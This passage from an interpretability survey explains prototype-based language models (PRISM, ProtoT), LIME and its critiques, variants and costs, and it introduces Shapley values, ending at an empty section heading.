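Ley and colleagues measured the residual's importance by removing either the residual or the prototypes from a trained TinyStories model. The complete model has a perplexity of about 3.5, which means it is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.5 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rises to 6.6 without the residual and to about 11,000 without the prototypes.

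The prototypes therefore carry most of the prediction, but the residual is far from negligible. By one of the paper's measures, prototypes supply 94.1% of the positive support for the correct token, and by another the residual's share is 14.7%. The number of active prototypes changes the balance:

| Active prototypes per token | Residual's share | Increase in perplexity without the residual |
|---|---|---|
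| 8 | 16.0% | 2.6 times |
| 16 | 14.7% | 1.9 times |
| 32 | 13.0% | 1.4 times |
| 64 | 11.8% | 1.2 times |

With more active prototypes, the remainder is smaller, but the explanation is longer and the prototypes are less specific. In a story about a dragon, the strongest prototype in the 16-prototype model favoured vague words such as "story", "bird" and "new", while the strongest in the eight-prototype model favoured "dragon", "knight" and "king".

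These tests also do not show that the prototypes are meaningful. Removing them hurt performance almost as much in the version trained without clustering terms, even though its prototypes resembled no real text. For the larger models, the main results table gives reconstruction errors between 0.06 and 0.09, but reconstruction error doesn't measure how much worse the predictions would be without the residual.

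### Accuracy from 124 million to 1.6 billion weights

PRISM costs little to run. In the largest model, 16,384 prototypes add 1.7% to the number of weights, and training runs at 97.3% of the usual speed. To measure the effect on quality, Ley and colleagues trained pairs of models, with and without prototypes, on 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge:

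| Training text | Size of the backbone | Accuracy: ordinary / PRISM | Perplexity: ordinary / PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 124 million | 44.2% / 42.9% | 21.5 / 23.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.2% / 44.9% | 17.8 / 20.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.4% / 45.2% | 16.2 / 18.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.9% / 49.0% | 15.2 / 16.0 |
| Nemotron (web pages, code and science) | 1.6 billion | 49.7% / 47.3% | 15.5 / 17.9 |

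PRISM's average accuracy was never more than 2.5 percentage points below the matched model's, but the gap could be larger on individual tests. The 760-million-weight PRISM scored nine points lower on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. PRISM also had worse perplexity in every pair.

The tie at 1.6 billion weights does not prove that PRISM's disadvantage disappears as models grow, because that run used different settings from the runs with smaller models, including more prototypes with fewer of them active. Ley and colleagues call it a later, stronger run. On Nemotron, with a model of the same size, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach the accuracy that the ordinary transformer reached with 10 billion.

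### Tracing an output to training text

Ley and Adebayo's earlier post describes a simple form of attribution that credits the training passages nearest to each active prototype in proportion to the prototype's activation. This needs no extra computation once the passages are collected. But it measures only how closely a passage resembles a prototype, so a passage may get credit without having had much effect on the model.

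Influence functions are the standard way to estimate an effect. They ask how the model's loss on a particular output would change if one training example counted slightly more:

$$I=g_{\text{output}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_{\text{example}}$$

Each *g* is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss on that text would change with each weight in the model. *H*, called the Hessian, describes how the gradients change when the weights change. For a model with 124 million weights, *H* has about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

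Ley and colleagues shrink the problem by calculating influence only through the prototypes. Each place in the training text activates only a few prototypes, so it can be scored later from a short record of the active prototypes, their activations, the next token and a summary of what the prototypes alone predicted. Clustering also makes the calculation more stable, because prototypes that represent separate groups of contexts interact less. The condition number of the matrix that describes these interactions measures how much the calculation can magnify errors. In a TinyStories model, it fell from about 62 million without clustering to 456 with the strongest clustering.

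With stored records, PRISM answered a query 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a strong post hoc approximation, on the same graphics processor (Ley and colleagues round this to about 500). Nearly all of the gain comes from the records, since calculating influence through the prototypes without them was only about twice as fast. The comparison is per query, so it excludes the work of creating the records.

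The stored records recovered about 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5%. PRISM's rankings also overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC, an approximation that Ley and colleagues do not treat as ground truth. The test covered only five contexts from children's stories and used a model with 124 million weights.

A more basic limit is that the calculation keeps the residual fixed while the prototypes move. Recomputing the residual after each move would cancel the change exactly and leave the token scores the same. The result therefore describes influence through one chosen part of the model. Removing a training passage would also change the backbone, and so change which prototypes become active. The direct test is to remove the highest-ranked passages, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Ley and colleagues name retraining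 studies as an important next step.

### Turning prototypes down

Each prototype contributes a separate term to the sum, so a user can reduce that contribution without retraining the model. Ley and colleagues tried this with sexual content. They ran a keyword search on the tokens each prototype favours and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. Using prompts designed to elicit explicit content, they generated 50,000 pairs of texts, one text in each pair with the flagged prototypes suppressed and one without. Another language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for sexual content and for writing quality.

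With suppression, the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while writing quality stayed at about 1.0, the rating for understandable text with some awkwardness or repetition. Of the 555 texts originally rated 2 for sexual content, the highest rating, 475 dropped to 0 and none stayed at 2. However, about 12% of the 17,170 texts originally rated 0 received a higher rating.

PRISM suppressed each flagged prototype by subtracting five times its contribution, which goes further than deleting it. It did this even for prototypes too weak to be among the active ones. Subtracting 20 times the contribution made writing quality collapse. The keyword search also caught prototypes for general language about gender. One favoured "woman", "girl" and "transgender", so the method would probably distort harmless texts on those subjects too. Ley and colleagues acknowledge the false positives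 and leave stricter filtering to later work.

A gentler experiment kept the model fixed and learned small adjustments to the active prototypes for each of four multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy rose by 2.72 points, compared with 0.32 points when the same procedure was used with a sparse autoencoder, a post hoc method that learns its own set of components from a finished model's hidden states. On a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb, the adjustments turned down a prototype for colour and light, turned up prototypes for electricity and heat, and changed the answer from "white light" to "heat". More than half of the average gain came from a single test, and neither method gave consistent gains on questions with two options.

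These experiments show that the prototypes can be used to control the output. This is good evidence for the last step of the explanation, where changing a term changes the scores by a known amount.

### The layers before the prototypes

PRISM keeps the design of the transformer that produces the hidden state. In the largest model, this transformer has 48 layers. In Timmy's story, the explanation shows that the hidden state was close to a prototype for practical action, but not how the model produced that state from the words "something breaks". Ley and colleagues say that PRISM exposes only the final interface of the transformer's computation. PRISM also explains one token at a time, and they leave open whether those explanations can be combined to explain a whole sentence or document.

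Training with prototypes affects the later layers. Ley and colleagues measured whether similar hidden states tend to share prototypes at the end of the model. On their score, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PRISM's score rose from 0.718 at layer 10 to 0.939 at the output, while an ordinary transformer's, judged against the same prototypes, rose from 0.296 to 0.597. PRISM's late layers are therefore organised in a way that matches the prototypes, although the score does not show what steps those layers carry out. Ley and colleagues suggest placing prototypes inside the transformer's layers in future models.

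### Prototypes in place of attention

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, do put prototypes inside the layers. Their model, ProtoT, uses them to replace attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. Each layer has 32 prototypes, and each prototype controls one channel. A write gate compares every earlier token with the prototypes and divides the token's information among the channels. The channel then holds a weighted average of what it has received:

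$$m_{i,k}=\frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{j,k}\,V(x_j)}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{j,k}}$$

Here *V*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is the information from token *j*, *w<sub>j,k</sub>* is the share of it that the write gate sends to channel *k*, and β<sub>k</sub> is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older tokens count less. With β<sub>k</sub> at 0.9, a token's weight halves after about 6.6 further tokens. A read gate compares the current token with the prototypes and sets how much to take from each channel. All information between tokens passes through 32 averages, so mixing unrelated topics in one channel blurs them. This favours channels that specialise.

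Yordanov and colleagues compared ProtoT with three other designs of similar size. They trained all four on 250 million tokens, a small fraction of what PRISM received. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests, and the writing score comes from a language model that compared pairs of generated texts:

| Model | Perplexity | GLUE score | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style transformer (ordinary attention) | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
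| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1,042 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1,021 |

The computation ProtoT needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas ordinary attention's grows with the square of the length. But the narrow channels limit how well ProtoT uses long texts. When Yordanov and colleagues lengthened the context of a small ProtoT from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, its perplexity worsened from 80.7 to 83.0, while the other three designs improved.

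To test whether the channels specialise, Yordanov and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the texts that activated each prototype most and asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how clearly one theme stood out. ProtoT's prototypes averaged 6.5, compared with 5.9 for the best sparse-autoencoder features from the ordinary transformer, 5.0 for its attention heads and 3.2 for a baseline meant to show no real pattern. ProtoT's lead over the sparse-autoencoder features is small relative to the spread of the ratings. GPT-5.1 also counted an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype, so a single name for a channel usually leaves something out.

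Interventions give stronger evidence because they test how a prototype affects the output. Disabling a prototype that responded to female terms lowered the probability of "women" by up to 16.6%, though the average drop was 3.1%. Disabling one for male terms raised the probability of "women" by up to 17%, and disabling a neutral one made almost no difference. Disabling prototypes related to New Zealand lowered the probability of that name by 10% on average. Overall perplexity usually changed by less than 1%.

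These experiments intervene deeper in the computation than PRISM's, since they alter how information moves between tokens in the middle of the network. However, ProtoT's prototypes are vectors that no loss term or projection ties to training text. A user can look up which passages activate a prototype, but without such a tie, "this looks like that" does not describe how the model works. Each layer also contains an ordinary feed-forward network, which the prototypes do not explain. Yordanov and colleagues warn against trusting the prototypes' labels too much, because some prototypes respond to several unrelated things.

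## LIME: explaining one prediction by changing the input

Prototypes can only explain a model built or trained to use them. Most models in use have none, and a person affected by a decision usually cannot retrain the model that made it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains single predictions of a finished model and needs only query access. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Knab, Marton and colleagues surveyed its many variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) and counted more than 21,000 papers that cite the original.

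Like TREPAN, LIME fits a surrogate to a model's outputs, but the surrogate only has to match the model near one input, whereas TREPAN's tree has to imitate the network for every possible input. A simple formula may describe a complicated model well enough around a single patient or sentence, just as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve.

### Switching pieces off

LIME first divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise. The pieces are words in a text, or superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours) in a photograph. The model may use a different representation, such as lists of numbers that stand for words, but the explanation refers only to the pieces.

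LIME then makes hundreds or thousands of copies of the input and switches off random pieces in each, by deleting words or greying out superpixels. It sends every copy to the model and records the output, usually the probability of one class. It then fits a linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The linear model assigns each piece a weight and adds up the weights of the pieces that are present.

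Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input *x* as the solution to this problem:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the model and *g* is a candidate surrogate from a family *G* of simple models. The first term measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near *x*:

$$L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

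Each *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros that records which pieces the copy keeps. For each copy, the formula squares the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's and multiplies it by the copy's weight π<sub>x</sub>(*z*), then adds up the results. The weight falls as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, and the neighbourhood width σ controls how quickly.

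The second term, Ω, penalises complicated surrogates. For texts and images it is infinite if the surrogate uses more than *K* pieces, so the user sees at most *K* words or patches. Finding the best *K* pieces exactly would take too long. LIME therefore selects *K* pieces with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

In 2016, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. It took about ten minutes for Inception, an image network from Google. LIME spends nearly all of this time querying the model, so explanations take longer for slower models.

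### "This is not bad"

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) use the sentence "This is not bad" as an example in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, a short position paper. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a sentence is positive, and that only "not" and "bad" affect its output. LIME can then make four different copies. With invented outputs and equal weights for all four copies, the fit looks like this:

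| Words kept | Model's output | Surrogate's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 0.675 | +0.225 |
| "not" only | 0.4 | 0.625 | −0.225 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.325 | −0.225 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.275 | +0.225 |

The surrogate starts from 0.275 and adds 0.35 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad". Each weight is the word's average effect on the model's output. Adding "not" raises the output by 0.8 if "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.1 if it isn't, which averages 0.35. Adding "bad" raises the output by 0.5 if "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 if it isn't, which averages 0.05.

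The surrogate misses every point by 0.225 because the meaning depends on how the words combine, and a linear model has one weight per word and none for pairs. A small decision tree could reproduce all four outputs exactly. LIME's objective allows trees, but Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models in all their experiments.

Equal weights correspond to a very wide neighbourhood. The explanation changes when copies with missing words count less:

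| Weight of a copy for each missing word | Weight of "not" | Weight of "bad" | Error for the full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| Halved | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.007 |

As the neighbourhood narrows, the two weights approach 0.8 and 0.5, the amounts by which the output drops when each word is removed on its own from the full sentence. The surrogate is then almost exact for the sentence itself but unreliable further away. With neither word present, the surrogate in the last row gives an impossible probability of −0.24. Each of the three rows is correct for its own neighbourhood, but the weight of "bad" is eight times larger in the last row than in the first, and a user normally sees only one row.

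Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on this sentence with a neural network and got positive weights for both words. They explain that only the two words together made the network's output positive. Without this explanation, a reader might conclude that "bad" on its own makes the output more positive.

### The argument for flexibility

The position paper gives five reasons for keeping the explanation separate from the model. The most important is that designers can then choose the most accurate model. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that no short list of rules could classify a sentence's sentiment well, because the vocabulary is too large and words interact, as in "not bad".

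Separating the explanation from the model also leaves the type of explanation open. A prototype network can only offer prototypes, but people may want other things from an explanation, such as the evidence against a decision or the change that would reverse it. They also tolerate different amounts of detail. Ribeiro and colleagues mention people who found 41 rules overwhelming and a user who patiently worked through 29,050. The explanation can also use different features from the model, such as words when the model never handles whole words.

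The last two reasons concern engineering. A company that replaces its model can keep the form of explanation its staff already know. It can also explain two models in the same terms when choosing between them, whereas comparing a list of rules with a tree is difficult.

The last two advantages still hold, but the first has weakened. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could assume that interpretable models were usually less accurate. Since then, prototype networks such as OPAL have matched or beaten ordinary networks on photographs of birds and cars.

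The position paper also describes several limits of this approach. Explanations of single predictions are hard to combine into a picture of the whole model, and they can contradict one another because a flexible model may use the same feature differently in different cases. User feedback is harder to build into a closed model. A closed model may also be unacceptable where an exact explanation is legally or ethically required. An interpretable model is the better choice when a few well-chosen features make it just as accurate.

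*Why Should I Trust You?* also describes two limits of LIME itself. If the model is very irregular even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful to its outputs. LIME also cannot explain behaviour that does not depend on particular pieces of the input. For example, a model that labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint does not depend on any particular superpixel. For the same reason, LIME would probably miss the JPEG traces that misled Hoffmann and colleagues' bird classifiers, since the traces cover the whole photograph.

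### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), who helped develop both the Bayesian Case Model and ProtoPNet, argues the opposite in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin holds that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

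Rudin considers a second problem more important. An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly and still rely on different features from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear. Rudin argues that ProPublica's model could therefore have picked up race even if COMPAS depended on race only through those correlations. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

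The alternative is to use an interpretable model from the start. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about a person. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules, produced a model that fits in three lines:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or has more than three.
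- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. Rudin concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, while an interpretable model let the researchers find errors in the data and improve the predictions by more than 1%. Rudin proposes that the law should forbid closed models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

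Both sides agree that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, as Ribeiro and colleagues had already written. They disagree about whether a partial match is useful. LIME partly answers the complaint about the unlucky tenth, because it can measure how well the surrogate fits the altered copies of each input. If the software displays this error, a user who sees 0.225 for every version of "This is not bad" would know not to take the weights at face value.

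LIME is also less prone to the COMPAS problem than ProPublica's model was. ProPublica used records of real people, in which race, age and criminal history vary together. LIME changes each feature independently of the others. If the model doesn't use a feature, switching it off leaves the output the same, and with enough altered copies of the input, the feature's weight should be near zero. LIME has to query the model to do this, and ProPublica could not query COMPAS.

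Other replies to Rudin are more practical. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that many systems already exist or are inaccessible, and that only post hoc methods can be added to them. Rudin's proposed law would affect what companies sell in future, but would not help a patient whose hospital already uses a closed model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations of single predictions can reveal details that a summary of the whole model misses. It recommends refining and systematically validating these explanations instead of abandoning them.

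Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend such methods for medicine in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, comparing them to idealised scientific models, which are literally false but still help people understand and predict. They also note that doctors' own explanations often don't describe how they reached a judgement. In a study they cite, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system also highlighted regions of the X-ray. But they also cite a study in which explanations without any content produced about as much reported trust as real ones, and another in which people and AI systems together did worse with explanations than without. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example of a system with highlighted punctuation marks shows that better decisions would not prove the explanations are faithful.

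In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) address the dispute by measuring how well a model's outputs can be reconstructed from explanations. They reason that an accurate account of what each feature does should contain enough information to do this. For LIME, they collect the explanations of many inputs and average each feature's contribution at each value, which gives one curve per feature. They then add up the curves to make a prediction for any new input and compare it with the model's. They also deliberately damaged explanations and checked which quality measures detected the damage. Infidelity, an established measure, failed to detect explanations whose contents they had shuffled, and measures that reward short or simple explanations gave the damaged versions better scores, so a good score on such a measure is weak evidence that an explanation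 is accurate.

### What the first users did with it

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew and with people. For the tests on models, they trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any product review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is encouraging, but the classifiers were decision trees and sparse linear models, which are among the easiest models for LIME to imitate and the least in need of explanation.

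The tests with people used messages from two online discussion groups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. A classifier for these messages was right 94.0% of the time on test data from the same collection, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appears in the headers of 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages are about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand and tried both on 819 web pages about each subject:

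| Classifier | Accuracy on messages from the same collection | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier scored higher on the usual test data. The participants were paid online workers with no expertise in machine learning. They saw explanations of six messages, each explanation containing at most six words, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. Each of the four ways to produce the explanations and choose the messages had 100 participants.

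Most participants picked the better classifier whichever method they saw, and they did best with LIME explanations of messages chosen by SP-LIME, an algorithm that selects messages whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible without repeating each other. The simpler explanation method in the comparison removed the most influential words until the prediction changed. It also worked well, so much of the benefit probably comes from showing people any reasonable list of influential words.

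Other workers improved the bad classifier by marking words to delete. Ribeiro and colleagues started with ten workers and retrained the classifier separately for each. Five new workers then marked words to delete from each of the ten classifiers, and another round brought the total to 250. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy rose on the web pages, which none of the workers had seen. With SP-LIME, each chain of three workers removed about 200 words. Of these, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers, so they largely agreed on what was irrelevant.

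In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, who all had some training in machine learning. In one, the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

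| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of it may come from having more time to think. The flaw was also easy for LIME to reveal, because snow fills whole superpixels and is easy to recognise. The experiment shows that LIME can expose a visible shortcut, but not how often it would miss a subtle one.

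### Different runs, different widths

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early warning about this and other sources of uncertainty. Knab and colleagues list instability as one of five groups of problems that LIME's variants try to solve, along with neighbourhoods that are not really local, poor fidelity, explanations that are hard to read, and slowness. They note that when explanations vary, a user cannot tell whether the cause is LIME or the model. Using more copies makes the explanation more stable but slower to compute.

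In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what LIME returns in a simple case. They studied the version for tables of numbers, which divides each feature's values into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training data. For each altered copy, the surrogate receives as input only whether each value is in the same range as the original. They assumed that the model being explained is linear, so that the correct explanation is obvious.

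The reassuring part of their result is that LIME's weights approach fixed values, given by an exact formula, as the number of copies grows. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so four times as many copies halve it. For a given feature, the weight is proportional to its true effect, and features that the model ignores get a weight of zero.

The neighbourhood width causes more trouble. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain the function 10*x*<sub>1</sub> − 10*x*<sub>2</sub>, in which two features matter equally and eight others do not matter. With a width of 1, LIME gave the two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, so one seemed nearly three times as important as the other. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's weight fell to zero. The formula itself gives zero at that width, so more copies would not have helped.

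This happens because the surrogate compares copies inside a range with copies outside it. Suppose a feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, and the input's value is 0.5, which lies in the range from 0 to 0.67. The middle of that range is 0.34. After weighting, the copies centre on a point between the input's value and the average, and the width determines how close that point is to each. At a width of about 0.69, the point is the middle of the range. Copies inside and outside the range then have the same average value, so the surrogate gives the feature a weight of zero, however strongly the feature affects the model. At slightly smaller widths, the formula gives the weight the wrong sign.

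Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose the width. They also showed that the surrogate's output for the input itself is generally wrong, even though the model is linear, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from the sizes of the weights. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extended the analysis to LIME's default settings and to other kinds of model. With these settings, LIME again ignores features that a linear model does not use, but it can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into boxes, such as decision trees. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) is more favourable and proves that the explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees when there are many copies. None of these proofs covers a large neural network. A user can repeat an explanation with several widths and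 distrust any weight that changes a lot, but each repetition needs a new set of queries or at least a new fit.

### A thousand queries for one explanation

The number of queries hardly matters for a small classifier on a laptop, but with a large language model the user pays for each one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, put the usual number at about 1,000 queries per explanation. Explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 inputs would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. A user who wants the explanations to save money, for instance by shortening a long prompt, can spend more on them than the shorter prompt saves.

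Liu and colleagues explain a cheap model, called a proxy, in place of the expensive one. This can work because language models often respond alike to similar inputs. It can also fail, so they check the proxy in two ways. Before using it for a task, they compare explanations from both models on a sample of up to 50 inputs. They use a statistical test to check whether the proxy's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of those made by querying the expensive model directly. For each new input, they also check that the two models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they use the expensive model to produce the explanation.

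Fidelity here means how often the surrogate correctly predicts GPT-4o's outputs for altered copies of the input. The results for LIME, with the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B as the proxy in the third column, were as follows:

| Task | Fidelity when LIME queries GPT-4o | Fidelity when LIME queries the proxy | Cost reduction with the best proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 91.7% | 89.6% | 10.3 times |
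| Multiple-choice exam questions | 88.0% | 80.8% | 4.8 times |
| Short answers to questions | 97.7% | 89.4% | 12.4 times |

The savings include the cost of checking the proxy and falling back on GPT-4o. Savings were smallest on the exam questions, presumably because the two models disagreed more often. The test for whole tasks rarely approved an unsuitable proxy, but with LIME it rejected roughly a fifth to a quarter of the suitable ones. Longer texts are harder for LIME even without a proxy. On full-length film reviews, the surrogate fitted directly to GPT-4o predicted only 78.4% of GPT-4o's outputs.

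Liu and colleagues then used explanations to shorten prompts that contain worked examples. They removed the least important examples while GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. On school mathematics problems, they removed 35.5% of the examples with proxy explanations, compared with 37.2% with direct explanations and 25.3% with random deletion. These explanations came from Kernel SHAP, a similar method that estimates Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. In another test, they added harmful examples to prompts for sentiment analysis until accuracy fell below 80%. Deleting the examples that proxy explanations marked as harmful raised accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.2% for direct explanations.

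A surrogate fitted to the outputs of a proxy model, Qwen, describes GPT-4o's sentiment judgements almost as well as one fitted to GPT-4o, although it contains no information about GPT-4o's weights. LIME's surrogates are therefore faithful to a model's outputs, which another model can share, and not to the computation inside it.

### Learning from past answers

LIME also needs a number to fit, such as a probability, but a language model's written answer is text. Liu and colleagues got a number by measuring how similar each new answer was to the original one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a different method, which uses only the text of the answers to estimate which sentences of the prompt influenced any given sentence of an answer.

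They first collect prompts and answers from the language model and train a surrogate on them. The surrogate gives each pair of prompt and answer a number called its energy, which is low if the two fit together. It learns this by comparing real pairs with false ones, such as part of a prompt combined with part of the answer to a different prompt. A second, smaller network then learns to select sentences from the prompt by reducing this loss:

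$$E(\text{selected},\,y_T)-E(\text{rest},\,y_T)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here *E* is the energy, *y<sub>T</sub>* is the part of the answer to be explained, and *m* lists how strongly the network selects each prompt sentence. The selected sentences should fit that part of the answer well, and the rest should fit it badly. The last term keeps the selection short. After training, the small network explains a new answer in a single step, without querying the language model.

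This avoids querying the language model again for each explanation, but it loses LIME's main strength, which is changing the input and observing what happens. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational and not causal. If two sentences often appear together in prompts and only one of them affects the answers, a surrogate trained on past answers may assign importance to both, much as ProPublica's model may have assigned importance to race. They offer an optional step that sends shortened prompts to the language model during training and updates the surrogate with the new answers. This restores some of the evidence from changing the input, but it requires more queries. The training also has to be repeated for every language model.

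### Describing a class in words

Someone who queries an image classifier online may have no suitable photographs to alter. For this situation, *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that explains a whole class instead of a single prediction, by searching for a text description that the classifier associates strongly with the class.

UNBOX starts with a short text, which an image generator turns into a picture. The classifier returns the probability that the picture belongs to the chosen class. UNBOX compares this probability with a moving average of earlier ones to check whether the text is improving, and with a target value to check how much the probability still has to rise. It describes both results to two language-model agents, one that suggests changes and one that rewrites the text. The agents try a different scene or subject if the probability stays low,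 and adjust details if it is already high. UNBOX records the most successful texts and the words in them, and the best of these words become the description of the class.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the method on three image collections, including Waterbirds, in which the background tends to match the type of bird. They report results competitive with methods that have access to a classifier's weights, and they used the descriptions to find misleading correlations. LIME records only class probabilities, though it needs an input to start from, so they are mistaken in writing that it cannot work in this setting because it needs more than class probabilities.

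The UNBOX paper also says that the method recovers insight into a model's "internal reasoning". But the method finds pictures that receive a high probability, which is evidence about the model's outputs. If "a gull above the open sea" scores highly as a waterbird, the classifier may have responded to the gull, the sea or both. Finding out which requires changing one and keeping the other. UNBOX can also discover only features that its agents can put into words and its image generator can draw.

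## Shapley values: dividing a prediction among its inputs

LIME's weights depend on the chosen width of its neighbourhood. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a feature-attribution method that has no such width. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, and Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive explanation has the same three desirable properties. SHAP has since become one of the most widely used explanation methods. But the proof doesn't specify what it means to remove a feature from an input, and researchers still disagree about that and about what users can conclude from the values SHAP assigns.

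### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. This is difficult because a member's contribution depends on who is already there. A goalkeeper, for example, adds a lot to a football team that has none but very little to a team that already has one. Shapley imagined the members joining one at a time, in every possible order, and gave each member the average of the amounts they added on joining.

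In SHAP, the members are the features of an input, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it knows only the features in the set *S*. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all *M* features. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*.

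The sentence "This is not bad" has only two words that matter, so there are two orders. With the same invented outputs as before (0.9 for both words, 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.5 for neither), the calculation is short:

| Order | "not" adds | "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not" joins first | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| "bad" joins first | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.05 |

LIME gave the same two weights when all four copies of the sentence counted equally, with its error spread evenly over the copies. SHAP starts from 0.5, the model's output with neither word, so its explanation adds up to exactly 0.9 for the full sentence. But it is off by 0.45 for each word alone; for "not", it predicts 0.85, while the model's output is 0.4.

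### What the axioms guarantee

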